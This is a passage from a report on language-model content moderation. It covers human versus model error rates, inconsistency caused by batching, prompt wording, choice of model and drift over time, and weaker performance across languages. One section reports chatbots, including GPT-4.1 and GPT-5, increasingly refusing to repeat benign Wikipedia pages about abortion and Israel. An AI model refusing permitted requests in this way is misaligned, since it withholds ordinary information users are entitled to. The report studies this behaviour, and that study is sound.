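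TikTok also announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, and it cut more trust-and-safety jobs around the world in July 2026. According to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026), the company described the July cuts as a reorganisation around fewer hubs and did not attribute them to AI. Job losses are therefore a poor measure of how much moderation work models have taken over.

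X says in its *TERREG Report 2025*, a yearly account of how it handles terrorist content in the European Union, that it detects and moderates violations with machine-learning models, hand-written rules and large language models, but it does not say how much each contributes. In 2025, users in the EU submitted 4,351 complaints asking X to restore content moderated under its policy on violent and hateful entities, and X granted 450 of them, about 10%. Language models may have made some of those errors, but the report does not show which kind of system made each decision.

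YouTube has been even less specific. Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses AI moderation concerns after reporting 12 million channel terminations* reports that YouTube closed about 12 million channels in 2025, most of them for spam, scams, impersonation and similar deception, and used AI tools to find many of them. People handle the more complex cases and the appeals. YouTube says on its help pages that its software acts alone only when its confidence is high and otherwise passes the content to a trained reviewer. Neither source mentions language models.

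Reddit's project is the closest to the policy-as-prompt method. Volunteers moderate Reddit's more than 100,000 communities, and many rely on Automod, which matches posts against keywords and patterns they write. In August 2026 Reddit announced that a new tool, Rules Hub, and two other systems would take over this work. According to The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), a language model reads each post and judges whether a community's rule was meant to cover it. Reddit had tested the tool in over 700 communities and was opening it to all new communities.

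The volunteers keep a good deal of control. Social Media Today reports that they choose which rules the model enforces and whether a match sends a post to their queue, filters it or removes it. They can preview the results before turning a rule on and read logs afterwards. Rules Hub replaces a keyword filter, while Meta's models are taking over from people who could have read the whole post. A keyword filter cannot tell when a slur is being quoted, so a language model would need only moderate skill to improve on Automod's handling of the bus post.

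### How often do human moderators get it wrong?

Human moderators disagree with each other and with their own supervisors. The percentage of posts they agree on can hide this, because most posts break no rules, and two people can agree on nearly all of them without agreeing about what does. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 posts and each flags 30, but only five posts are flagged by both. Each has flagged 25 posts that the other would have left up, yet they agree on 950 posts, or 95%. Two people flagging 30 posts each at random would agree on about 942. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In this example it is about 0.14.

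Good public figures on how often professional moderators make mistakes are scarce. Most public datasets of harmful content carry labels from crowd workers, who disagree considerably, as a team at Google points out in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024). The team's experiment gives an indirect measure of trained reviewers' error rates. When a language model highlighted the passages in a post that might break a rule, the reviewers' precision and recall each rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. Neither can exceed 100%, so without help the reviewers scored at most 91% on each. They therefore missed at least 9% of violations, and at least 9% of the posts they flagged broke no rule.

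Human reviewers' judgments can shift considerably with training. Meta has reviewers label samples of content to estimate how much of what people see breaks its rules. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by roughly half in a single quarter, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better training for reviewers and changes to their workflow. If that is right, reviewers had been substantially undercounting nudity, and an accuracy test based on their earlier labels would have counted some of a model's correct decisions as errors.

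A claim that a model "beats humans" can also mean different things depending on how much training and practice the humans had. Thomas and colleagues cite an OpenAI post reporting that GPT-4, a model from 2023, performed almost as well as reviewers with limited training but worse than experts.

Moderators' working conditions do not help them judge carefully. They spend seconds or minutes on each item, under policies that may change quickly. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that the work consisted of pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and animal abuse. Dupré notes that Meta has long outsourced some of its moderation to Kenya, where its contractor Sama faced accusations of running a sweatshop. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from the Australian university RMIT, notes that contractors in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for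 labelling extreme material used to train an early ChatGPT model. Those workers were annotators, not moderators, but they faced the same kind of material.

These conditions are a serious argument for automation, since nobody should have to watch such videos all day if software can recognise them. They also mean that a company may be comparing its model with overworked, badly paid moderators. Better conditions might also have reduced the moderators' mistakes, but researchers can't tell by how much if they only test the model against the existing workforce.

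### Tests outside Meta

Of the independent experiments from 2026, the one by Majumdar and colleagues on Bluesky comes closest to testing whether models make fewer mistakes than people. The best model caught far more violations than Bluesky's own service but also flagged some innocent posts. The model read every post, while the service probably never looked closely at most of them, so the experiment doesn't show what a trained moderator would have decided about the same posts.

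Older studies did compare models with the decisions of working moderators. Thomas and colleagues took 50,000 English comments that Google's reviewers had judged, 10,000 for each of four policies and 10,000 that broke no rule. They gave the policies to PaLM 2, a Google model that newer ones have since overtaken. Its best version agreed with the reviewers on 98.7% of the election misinformation cases and on 90% to 91% of those involving harassment, hate speech and violent extremism. The team treated the reviewers' verdicts as correct, so every disagreement counted against the model, even when the reviewer was wrong. A test designed this way can't show that a model makes fewer mistakes than people, only that it comes close to matching them.

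The more informative part of the paper is a trial on a live review queue covering more than 20 policies. The model only had to pick out posts that were clearly fine, so that people could spend their time on the rest. It cleared 41.5% of the queue and passed on 95.1% of the violations to reviewers. The other 4.9% got through without anyone seeing them. Reviewers also missed some of the violations they received, so the combination would catch fewer than the same reviewers would if they had time to read everything. They rarely have that time, so the trade-off may well be worthwhile.

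The same paper proposes using a model as a second opinion. The model and a reviewer judge the same post separately, and if they disagree, further reviewers look at it and the majority decides. This costs more than replacing the reviewer, which is partly why it appeals less to a company that wants to save money. The team estimated in 2024 that a human judgment cost around 100 times as much as a model's.

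Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2024), in *Watch Your Language*, tested models on the rules of individual Reddit communities, and their results are now mainly of historical interest. They gave GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 communities, and for each one 500 comments that moderators had removed and 500 that they had left up. In the median community, the model agreed with the moderators 64% of the time. Its precision was 83%, but its recall was only 40%, so it missed most of what the moderators had removed. Its accuracy was 82% in a community about films, but only 38.5% in one where scientists answer questions. Moderators there often need to know whether an answer is correct, and the model couldn't learn that from the rules in its prompt. The comments dated from 2016 and 2017, but the team collected the rules later, so the moderators may have been enforcing somewhat different rules.

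Current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5, so its scores are a poor guide to their performance, but the change in those scores between versions is still relevant. From the March 2023 version to the June 2023 version, median recall fell from 63% to 40% and precision rose from 75% to 83% on identical prompts and comments. A community that had tuned its settings in spring would have had a noticeably more lenient moderator by summer without changing anything.

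### From percentages to posts

Even a very accurate system makes many mistakes on a platform as large as Meta's. In its report on the third quarter of 2025, Meta says it removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted on Facebook and Instagram, and wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all items. Of the items removed, more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram broke the rules, and Meta estimates that about one removal in ten overall was a mistake.

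The two error rates describe the same mistakes with different denominators. If *r* is the share of all content that a platform removes and *p* is its precision, then

share of all content wrongly removed = *r* × (1 − *p*).

With *r* below 1% and *p* around 90%, the chance that any given post will be removed by mistake is below 0.1%. A user whose post has just been removed will care more about the chance that the removal was a mistake, which is roughly one in ten.

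0.1% of 100 billion posts is 100 million. This is an upper bound, since Meta says only that the true share is lower. With a tenth of removals wrong, Meta would have wrongly removed 20 million of every 100 billion posts if it removed 0.2% of content, and 80 million if it removed 0.8%. Both are consistent with what Meta has published. The quarter's total was hundreds of billions of posts, so the upper bound for the whole quarter is several times higher. These figures count only removals, not posts that Meta showed to fewer people.

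They also date from before the main rollout, which makes them a useful baseline for judging it. If the 13% reduction applied to all wrongful removals, 87 million of every 100 million would remain. Later reports may be harder to compare with the baseline, however, because Meta has said that it will also use AI to measure how much violating content remains on its platforms. If the measuring model misses the same posts as the moderating model, the published figures will understate how much violating content remains.

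Software can also make many of its mistakes at once. Meta reported in its update for the last quarter of 2025 that its error rate held steady except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives. Meta did not say how many posts this affected or which system had the bug.

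## Do language models decide like cases alike?

Two moderation systems can have the same error rate but make their mistakes on different posts. A platform that looks only at accuracy would treat them as interchangeable, but the choice matters to the person who wrote the bus post if one system leaves it up and the other takes it down. Due process requires deciding like cases alike, which accuracy doesn't measure. Language models are fairly consistent on posts that are clearly abusive or harmless, but on borderline posts the verdict can change with the wording of the prompt, the choice of model, or even the other posts the model reads at the same time.

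### Five kinds of consistency

A system can be consistent in one way but not another. Researchers test each kind of consistency by changing one thing that should not affect the decision and keeping everything else fixed.

| Kind of consistency | What changes | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Same post, judged twice | Nothing in the post, policy or model | Repeat the run and count the verdicts that change |
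| Same policy, reworded | The prompt's wording or layout, but not its meaning | Compare the verdicts post by post, as well as the accuracy |
| Different models | The model | Give each model the same policy and posts, and count disagreements |
| Similar posts | A detail that the policy treats as irrelevant, such as which religion a post insults | Compare the verdicts within matched pairs |
| Same service over time | The date | Rerun a fixed set of posts at intervals |

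The basic measure is the flip rate, the share of posts whose verdict changes. If a system flags a post with probability *p* each time it judges it, two independent runs disagree with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*).

If a system flags a post 99% of the time, two runs on that post will disagree about 2% of the time, compared with 48% for a post it flags 60% of the time. The flip rate, or how often two runs disagree, therefore depends heavily on how many borderline posts are in the test, and a rate measured on difficult cases will be too high for an ordinary day's posts.

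### The same post, judged twice

Setting the temperature to zero removes most, but not all, of the randomness from a model's verdicts. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) found that processing the same prompts one at a time instead of several at once changed 0.5% to 2.1% of decisions, because of tiny differences in the computer's arithmetic.

Batching posts, a common way to save money, had a much bigger effect. A platform can put many posts in one prompt and ask for a list of verdicts, so it doesn't have to resend the instructions with every post. Xie and Alanwar gave 2,000 social media comments to five small open models in batches of 25, then shuffled the comments into new batches and asked again. The models changed between 13% and 16% of their decisions about whether a comment was harmful. Rewording the instruction or renaming the items in the list changed at most 6.5%. Four larger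 models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 8% to 15% of their decisions after a shuffle.

This happens because each verdict depends on all the text before it. For the twelfth verdict, that text includes the other 24 comments and the model's own eleven earlier verdicts. The order of the comments mattered more than which comments were in the batch.

Ordinary accuracy checks would have missed most of this. The usual score for such a model is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen harmful comment above a harmless one. Batching moved that score by no more than about three points, up or down, on both the harm task and a second task, marking students' answers. The model Gemma-4 scored slightly better on harm in batches, although it flagged 49% of the comments when it read them alone and 31% when it read them together.

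The models were small, and they rated comments on a five-level scale of harm instead of applying a platform's policy. The comments came from a hate-speech collection with many ambiguous cases. On an easier task, identifying favourable business reviews, changing the batch altered only 3% to 4% of decisions. Xie and Alanwar recommend one post per prompt for ambiguous posts. A platform can avoid most of the extra cost by having the model process the instructions once and reusing the stored result for each post.

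### Equal accuracy, different answers

Palla and colleagues wrote the same moderation policy in several styles to test how the wording affected a model's decisions. They used 2,115 requests that users of a large music platform had typed to create playlists. The platform's moderators had labelled each request as harmless or as breaking a particular rule, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had to choose the right category. The model scored highest with a version of the policy that had sections and bullet points, and lowest with a wordy one.

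Two of the other prompt versions, one with altered punctuation and one more concise, had nearly the same average accuracy over five runs, at 0.7890 and 0.7897. That is a difference of fewer than two requests over the whole set. But their accuracy differed within individual categories, so the two prompts must have produced different answers to some of the same requests. When models or prompts with the same overall accuracy give different answers on individual cases, researchers call it predictive multiplicity.

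The accuracy figures alone leave a great deal open. Suppose prompt A is wrong on a share *e*<sub>A</sub> of posts, prompt B on a share *e*<sub>B</sub>, and both on a share *e*<sub>AB</sub>. For a yes-or-no decision, the share of posts on which they disagree is

*e*<sub>A</sub> + *e*<sub>B</sub> − 2*e*<sub>AB</sub>.

If each prompt is 79% accurate, each is wrong on 21 posts out of 100, and how often the prompts agree depends on whether they are wrong on the same 21.

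| Overlap between the errors | Posts both get wrong | Posts on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 21 | 0 |
| What chance would produce | about 4 | about 33 |
| None | 0 | 42 |

The playlist test had more than two categories, but the maximum is the same. Two prompts with Palla and colleagues' scores could therefore disagree on anywhere from almost none of the requests to nearly 900. The true figure is probably towards the low end, since one model reading two similar texts will tend to misjudge the same requests. Comparing accuracy by category can't establish the figure, and some of the differences may be random variation between runs. Finding it requires comparing the verdicts request by request. Without that comparison, a developer who chooses the concise version only because it is shorter is also unknowingly choosing which users' requests the system will refuse.

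Gomez, Machado and colleagues had already described the same problem in classifiers in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024). They repeated the last stage of training a language model to detect toxic text 40 times, changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a widely used public model. At least two of the 35 disagreed on roughly 30% of the test texts.

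A text counts toward that 30% even if only one version classifies it differently from the rest. If 34 versions flag a text and one doesn't, two versions picked at random disagree about it only 6% of the time. Gomez and colleagues therefore also calculated disagreement between pairs of versions, which was high too, especially for texts targeting certain groups. Most of the test collections also included texts chosen because they are hard for software to classify. But human annotators had judged some of the disputed texts unanimously, so human uncertainty doesn't explain all the disagreement.

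The versions also disagreed more about some groups than others. In one collection, they disagreed on 38% of statements about race and 20% of statements about women or men. Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin, and argue that a restriction on speech is arbitrary if it depends on a random seed, even when the result is right. When a platform moderates by prompt, its choices of punctuation and layout can have a similar effect, even though it doesn't retrain the model with new seeds.

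### Different models, different verdicts

In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Four were general-purpose language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Two were moderation endpoints from OpenAI and Mistral, which are ready-made services that score text for hate speech and other categories. The seventh was Google's Perspective API, an older tool that scores toxicity.

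The sentences came from templates. A typical sentence began with "All" or "Some", named one of 125 groups, and added an insult and sometimes a call to harm the group. Because the insults were the same for every group, any difference in score had to come from the group's name or from the system. The table gives the highest and lowest average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for hateful sentences about four targets.

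| Target | Highest average | Lowest average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Woke people" | 0.943 (Mistral's endpoint) | 0.417 (OpenAI's endpoint) | 0.526 |
| Christians | 0.970 (Mistral's endpoint) | 0.588 (GPT-4o and Perspective) | 0.382 |
| Asians | 0.999 (Mistral's endpoint) | 0.627 (Perspective) | 0.372 |
| Black people, using the most severe slur | 1.000 (Mistral's endpoint and Claude) | 0.810 (Perspective) | 0.190 |

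The scores that Fasching and Lelkes compare don't all measure the same thing, so they can't on their own support their conclusion that the choice of system largely determines what a platform treats as hate speech. A moderation endpoint's score is its confidence that a sentence belongs to a prohibited category, while the general-purpose models rated how severe the hate was, from 1 to 10. GPT-4o's average of 0.464 for "woke people" is roughly 5 out of 10, which the prompt described as moderate hate speech, and a platform could reasonably remove every sentence with that rating.

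The systems' cut-offs also differ. In the data, OpenAI's endpoint appeared to flag anything scoring above about 0.40, and Mistral's anything above about 0.63. OpenAI's average of 0.417 is just above its cut-off, so even the system that gave the lowest scores may have flagged many of the attacks on "woke people". The average doesn't show how many, because that endpoint's scores were often close to one end of the scale or the other.

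Another objection is that Fasching and Lelkes gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech. They prompted the models to rate a text and indicate whether it needed flagging, and left the definition out to see what each model would treat as hateful by default. Many platforms' rules protect people because of their race or religion but not their political views, so a model without a rule has to decide whether an attack on "woke people" counts. The systems agreed most about sexual orientation, gender and race, which most hate-speech policies cover, and least about educational background and interest groups, which most do not.

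A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix partly answers this objection. Fasching and Lelkes gave each of the four general-purpose models 1,000 sentences under ten prompts that varied in length, definition of hate speech and rating scale. Each model's ratings agreed closely across the ten prompts, scoring above 0.9 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, but the models still disagreed substantially with one another. At least for blunt sentences from a template, the choice of model mattered more than the wording of a short prompt. This may not hold for a full policy of a thousand words. When Majumdar and colleagues gave two models Bluesky's policy, one still wrongly flagged more than twice as many posts as the other, so a policy does not remove the disagreement. But the gap of 0.526 can't be used to estimate how much remains.

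Some of the widest gaps between models were over friendly statements. Mistral's endpoint gave friendly statements about "alt-right members" an average hate score of 0.957, while GPT-4o gave them 0.000. Claude treated friendly sentences containing slurs for Black people as almost certainly hateful, while OpenAI's endpoint scored them below 0.15. A platform could defensibly ban a slur in every context or ban only hostile uses of it, but it should make that choice in its policy rather than through its choice of supplier.

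### Similar posts, and posts that only look similar

The same sentences also show whether one system treats similar attacks alike. Averaged over the seven systems, scores ran from 0.822 for attacks on people's sexual orientation to 0.500 for identical attacks on interest groups such as animal rights activists. Whether this gap is inconsistent depends on the policy. Under a rule that protects sexual orientation but not hobbies or causes, the two attacks are different cases and should get different answers.

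A model's ratings didn't always match its yes-or-no verdicts either. Mistral Large generally flagged attacks on Christians once its rating passed about 0.4 on the converted scale, but it flagged attacks using slurs for Black people only above 0.6. A platform that applied one cut-off to the ratings would remove different posts than a platform that relied on the verdicts.

A moderator can also fail by treating different cases alike. The bus post and a real insult contain the same slur, and only the rule about quotation separates them. A model that reacts to the slur and overlooks the rule will consistently give both posts the same verdict, and one of those verdicts will be wrong. Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether models' verdicts follow the rule in the prompt.

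Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, judged 2,000 comments under four sets of rules, one each for a news livestream, an esports chat, a shopping site and a forum for programmers. Anything the rules did not forbid was allowed. The shopping site banned all insults, while the esports chat allowed most but not sexist ones. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues suggest that safety training taught the models to react to offensive words even where the rules permitted them.

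That may be right, but precision would probably have fallen anyway. When the rules forbid less, fewer comments break them, so a model that wrongly flags innocent comments at the same rate will have a larger share of wrong flags. Suppose 800 of the 2,000 comments break the shopping rules and 400 break the esports rules. A model that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of innocent comments under both sets of rules would make 640 correct flags and 240 wrong ones under the shopping rules, a precision of 0.73. Under the esports rules it would make 320 of each, a precision of 0.50. These counts are invented, but they show that almost the whole drop could occur even if the model followed both sets of rules equally well. A better test would use only the comments whose correct answer changes with the rules.

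In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) wrote three criteria and had each model judge each text under one criterion at a time. The appearance criterion covers conspicuously offensive wording, but not a mild, joking or quoted use. The intention criterion covers an author's hostility or support for harm, but not criticism or reporting. The demonstration criterion covers usable instructions for causing harm. For example, a question about how to commit a murder and get away with it falls under the intention criterion but not the demonstration criterion, because it contains no instructions.

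For each pair of criteria, the team counted how often a model got both answers right. A model that ignored the criterion would give the same answer twice and score zero on texts where the answers should differ. Tossing a coin for each answer would score 25%. The table compares intention with demonstration.

| Collection of texts | GPT-5.2, answers should match | GPT-5.2, answers should differ | Gemini 2.5 Pro, answers should match | Gemini 2.5 Pro, answers should differ |
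|---|---|---|---|---|
| News-site comments (Civil Comments) | 99% | 29% | 99% | 25% |
| Sensitive social media posts | 98% | 39% | 98% | 34% |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 85% | 53% | 91% | 47% |
| Messages to chatbots | 59% | 17% | 24% | 7% |

The models were better at separating offensive wording from hostile intent. When those two criteria called for different answers on the news-site comments, GPT-5.2 got both right 74% of the time and Gemini 72%. But under the appearance criterion alone, all the models flagged too much, including jokes and quotations that the criterion explicitly excluded, so a comment that quotes a slur to condemn it could be flagged. GPT-5.2 caught 94% of violations in the same comments, but only 63% of its decisions were correct.

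The correct answers in this test came from GPT-4.1 and fixed formulas rather than from people. GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as how neutral the author sounded, and the formulas turned the scores into labels. For instance, a text broke the intention rule only if it was about something harmful, the author seemed to approve, and the approval score exceeded the neutrality score by more than two points. Five people checked 200 examples, and their majority verdict matched the formulas on 84% of intention labels and 98% of demonstration labels.

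If the errors in the two sets of labels are independent, both labels are right in about 82% of pairs, so even a perfect model would score only about 82%. Faulty labels therefore account for some of the failures, but not for scores of 7% or 29%. The criteria were also short and artificial, and both companies have since released stronger models. Zhang and colleagues say that clearer, more instructional prompts might help with borderline cases. Even so, a platform can't assume that a model is applying a rule just because the rule is in the prompt.

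### The same service in another month

The best monitoring of changes over time is of chatbot refusals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) asked several models every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages and recorded when they refused. The study is useful evidence that a model's behaviour can change without an announcement while its name stays the same, although refusing to repeat an encyclopedia article is different from judging whether somebody's post breaks a rule.

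Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on one topic about Israel's image in the world rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusals of pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%. OpenAI announced neither change. The changes are less dramatic than they sound, since the abortion figure represents two pages. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, the system in the study most like a moderator of posts, did not change between its published updates.

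An apparent change may also be random. After the increase in refusals about abortion, Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 several pages 100 times each. It always refused "History of abortion" and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular checks. For such a page, two single checks would disagree 37.5% of the time even if the model never changed. Anyone who monitors a moderator this way therefore has to run each post several times on each date.

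In the Reddit moderation experiment by Kumar and colleagues, GPT-3.5 became noticeably more lenient between March and June 2023 on identical prompts and comments. Dai and colleagues' more recent results, which come from outside moderation, suggest that later models have also changed without announcement.

### What makes a system steadier?

The simplest protection against drift is to use a fixed version of the model and keep a record of the prompt. A platform that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can keep the same version for as long as it likes, but a platform that rents a model may have to switch when the supplier retires it. Using a fixed version doesn't make the model less sensitive to wording or to the other posts in a batch, and it preserves the model's existing mistakes.

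A more detailed policy also helps by leaving less for the model to decide. In the Bluesky experiment, adding specific rules and exceptions made moderation more consistent and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. Adding them takes little effort and addresses the gap in Fasching and Lelkes' prompt. Judging by Zhang and colleagues' results, though, models will still overlook some exceptions.

A platform can also run each post several times and take the majority verdict. If a model flags a post 75% of the time, two single verdicts disagree 37.5% of the time, but two majorities of nine independent runs disagree about 9% of the time. If the model flags a post exactly half the time, voting makes no difference.

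Voting works less well when the runs are not independent. Xie and Alanwar had models judge each batch in nine different orders and took the majority verdict. Of the verdicts that had changed from one batch to another, 52% to 60% still changed after voting, because each post had the same neighbours in all nine orders. Voting across fifteen different batches removed that problem, but in 8% to 18% of cases the result still differed from the model's verdict on the post alone. A majority vote averages out random variation but not a consistent bias, and it multiplies the cost of running the model.

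Disagreement between runs can be useful because it identifies the posts that a person should review. The reviewer may not settle the matter, since human moderators also disagree about borderline posts. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit's moderators, describes trolling and other subtle misbehaviour as a blind spot for language models. Human review at least gives a post individual attention instead of leaving the outcome to random variation.

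Another way to make decisions consistent is to use precedents. In *Case as Judge*, past cases vote on each new post, and software finds the relevant cases by comparing structured summaries of the posts. That software stays fixed when the policy changes, so the same post will normally be matched with the same precedents until staff edit the library. The platform can also show which cases decided the outcome. The method's weak point is how it measures similarity, since the posts worded most like the bus post may be insults that use the same slur.

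*CHAIRO* (Lu, Mou and Wu, 2026) trains a small model to reason from comparisons. To build the training data, software finds labelled posts that resemble each example, and a larger model works out a rule that fits them. The small model then learns to write out a rule, a comparison and its reasoning before the verdict. It reached an F1 score of 89.2. A system that looked up similar examples and derived the rule in separate steps scored 86.9, and one that derived the rule from each post alone scored 84.7.

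However, the experiment measured accuracy and did not test whether similar posts got similar answers. The finished model also generates its comparisons, with some randomness, instead of citing decisions that earlier users received, so they are not precedents in the legal sense. One example from Lu and colleagues is a remark that discriminating against people with low exam scores doesn't count as discrimination. The model classifies it as unsafe by comparing it to a cruder claim that low scores mean low ability. Many platforms would leave both up, and the comparison only reflects the standard in the training labels.

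Adding examples to an ordinary prompt helps less. When Dong and colleagues gave six models two worked examples, the models' average F1 score under changing rules rose by 0.03.

### Consistent mistakes

A list of banned words is perfectly consistent, and it removes the bus post every time. More consistent decisions are an improvement only if they are also right, and when they are wrong, consistency changes who suffers from the errors. Suppose a platform reviews 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 quote a slur to condemn it. A team of people misjudges one post in ten at random. A language model wrongly removes all 1,000 quotations and judges the rest correctly. Both are 90% accurate, but all of the model's errors fall on people who were condemning the slur.

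The human reviewers' mistakes affect all kinds of users, while the model's mistakes all affect people who are reporting abuse. A user who appeals to a different human reviewer has a 90% chance of a correct decision. If the same model reviews the appeal, it will probably repeat the error, and so may any other platform that uses it with a similar prompt. Gomez and colleagues use the term "algorithmic leviathan" for an algorithm that gains this much control over what people may say. On this view, disagreement between platforms gives users some protection, because a post that one system misjudges can still appear elsewhere.

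Uniform mistakes are easier to find and correct than scattered ones. A few dozen test posts with quoted slurs would expose the model's error, and a change to the prompt might fix it for everyone, whereas no single correction would fix the scattered mistakes of a hundred tired reviewers. But the test has to include friendly posts as well as hateful ones. A test of only hateful sentences would have made Mistral's endpoint look like the best of the seven systems that Fasching and Lelkes compared. Its scores on those sentences were the steadiest, with the middle half all within 0.014 of each other, because it gave nearly all of them a very high score. It also gave friendly sentences about blind people an average of more than 0.1, while most of the other systems stayed below 0.02 on friendly sentences in general.

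## Do language models work equally well across languages and dialects?

The bus post should get the same decision whether it is written in English, Arabic, or Hindi typed with Latin letters. Language models can't yet be relied on for this. In the most detailed recent tests, they missed far more hate speech in some languages than in others. Even within English, moderation software often flags reclaimed slurs and harmless mentions of minority groups. But older systems had similar weaknesses, and some languages had almost no moderation at all, so even a mediocre model could be an improvement for their speakers.

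### Why a model may do worse in some languages

Language models learn from text, and far more text is available in English than in any other language. Researchers call languages with little usable text "low-resource", even when they have many speakers. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed 22 specialists who work on such languages, mainly Tamil (about 80 million speakers), Swahili (about 100 million), Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. The available text can also be a poor guide to current usage. Quechua researchers complained that technology companies rely on old Bible translations and colonial-era documents.

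Words made of many meaningful parts also cause problems. Before a model processes a post, software splits it into fragments, usually sequences of letters that are common in the training text. This works well for English. In Quechua, the single word *rimanqakuma* means "they will definitely speak", with separate parts for speaking, the future and emphasis. Software trained on little Quechua often splits such words in the wrong places, which makes their meaning harder for the model to learn.

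Many people also mix languages in one post, or write one language in another's alphabet. Language-detection tools confuse Tamil-English text with Kannada-English or Telugu-English text, so a platform may not know which language it is moderating. Slang also changes. During the violence around Kenya's 2007–08 election, people spread hatred using the Swahili word for "spots", but by the 2022 election they were using a phrase from a popular song.

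A policy written in English may not fit local meanings. One Swahili researcher said that "dawg" is a friendly word in America but an insult in Kenya, and that Google's Perspective tool had judged it by American usage. In India, researchers found people using "shuttlecock" as an insult for Muslim women who wear the burqa. Countries also differ in which groups they protect, so *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of tests for Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam, drew on local experts and laws to choose which groups to include.

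The interviews show how errors arise but don't measure them. Some complaints concern older methods, such as reducing words to their roots, which current language models don't need. Scarce text, mixed languages and local meanings remain problems for these models.

### Testing hate speech in eleven languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five openly available systems on sentences that native speakers had written or checked. Some sentences were harmless but looked like hate speech, for example because they quoted it to object to it. Others were hateful but contained no slurs or swear words. The table shows results for six of the eleven languages from the two most capable systems, Qwen3Guard 8B and PolyGuard, which are both language models trained to identify harmful text.

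| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Portuguese | 26% | 12% | 64% | 4% |
| Polish | 31% | 19% | 64% | 3% |
| Mandarin | 23% | 24% | 61% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

PolyGuard missed less hate than Qwen3Guard, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless sentences in every language. Changing its threshold would not solve the problem in Arabic or Hindi. Given one hateful and one harmless sentence, PolyGuard scored the hateful one higher 87% of the time in English, 59% in Arabic and 54% in Hindi; guessing would give 50%. Individual native speakers could usually judge the sentences correctly, averaging 86% accuracy across hateful and harmless sentences in Arabic and 92% in Hindi.

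Neumann and colleagues mention an expectation that weaknesses outside English will become negligible as models improve. Comparing Qwen3Guard 8B with a much smaller version supports this for only some languages. In nine of the eleven, the larger model was much better at ranking hateful sentences above harmless ones, with an average score of 0.81 compared with 0.65 for the smaller model. In Arabic the larger model scored only 0.59 compared with 0.55, and in Hindi both scored 0.54.

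Qwen3Guard flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, but it also missed most of the hate in Hindi. Reporting only wrongful removals would therefore make Hindi speakers seem the most fairly treated.

These findings call for caution, partly because all three authors have ties to Tuteliq, which sells moderation software, including software based on the approach the paper favours. The two models were designed to check requests to chatbots, and the team gave them no platform policy. The hateful sentences came from only about 20 templates per language. Under PolyGuard, the differences between languages in missed hate were too large to be chance, but the differences in wrongful flags could be due to chance, although Sabadin and colleagues present Arabic as having both problems.

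Both models are also small by current standards. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger one, GPT-5.1, on real tweets from one day in September 2022. Native speakers had labelled the tweets, which were in Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. GPT-5.1 received a definition of hate speech in English and judged one tweet at a time. It caught a high share of the hateful tweets only by also flagging a great many innocent ones, partly because violations were even rarer than on Bluesky, at about 0.29% of the tweets.

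The models that Tonneau and colleagues tested did especially badly outside European languages. The team's scores by language are for Perspective, not GPT-5.1, and use average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1. Perspective scored 0.31 in French, 0.28 in Spanish, 0.11 in English, 0.08 in Arabic and 0.02 in Turkish. It did worse in English than in French and Spanish, so the amount of training text can't be the whole explanation.

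Translating every post into English first can make models worse at moderation. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) tested this approach on hateful memes in several languages and found that machine translation removed context the models needed, and every model did worse. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) warns that translation can also make a test misleading by turning a local slur or coded insult into something harmless, which inflates a system's score.

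### Dialects, reclaimed slurs and minority groups

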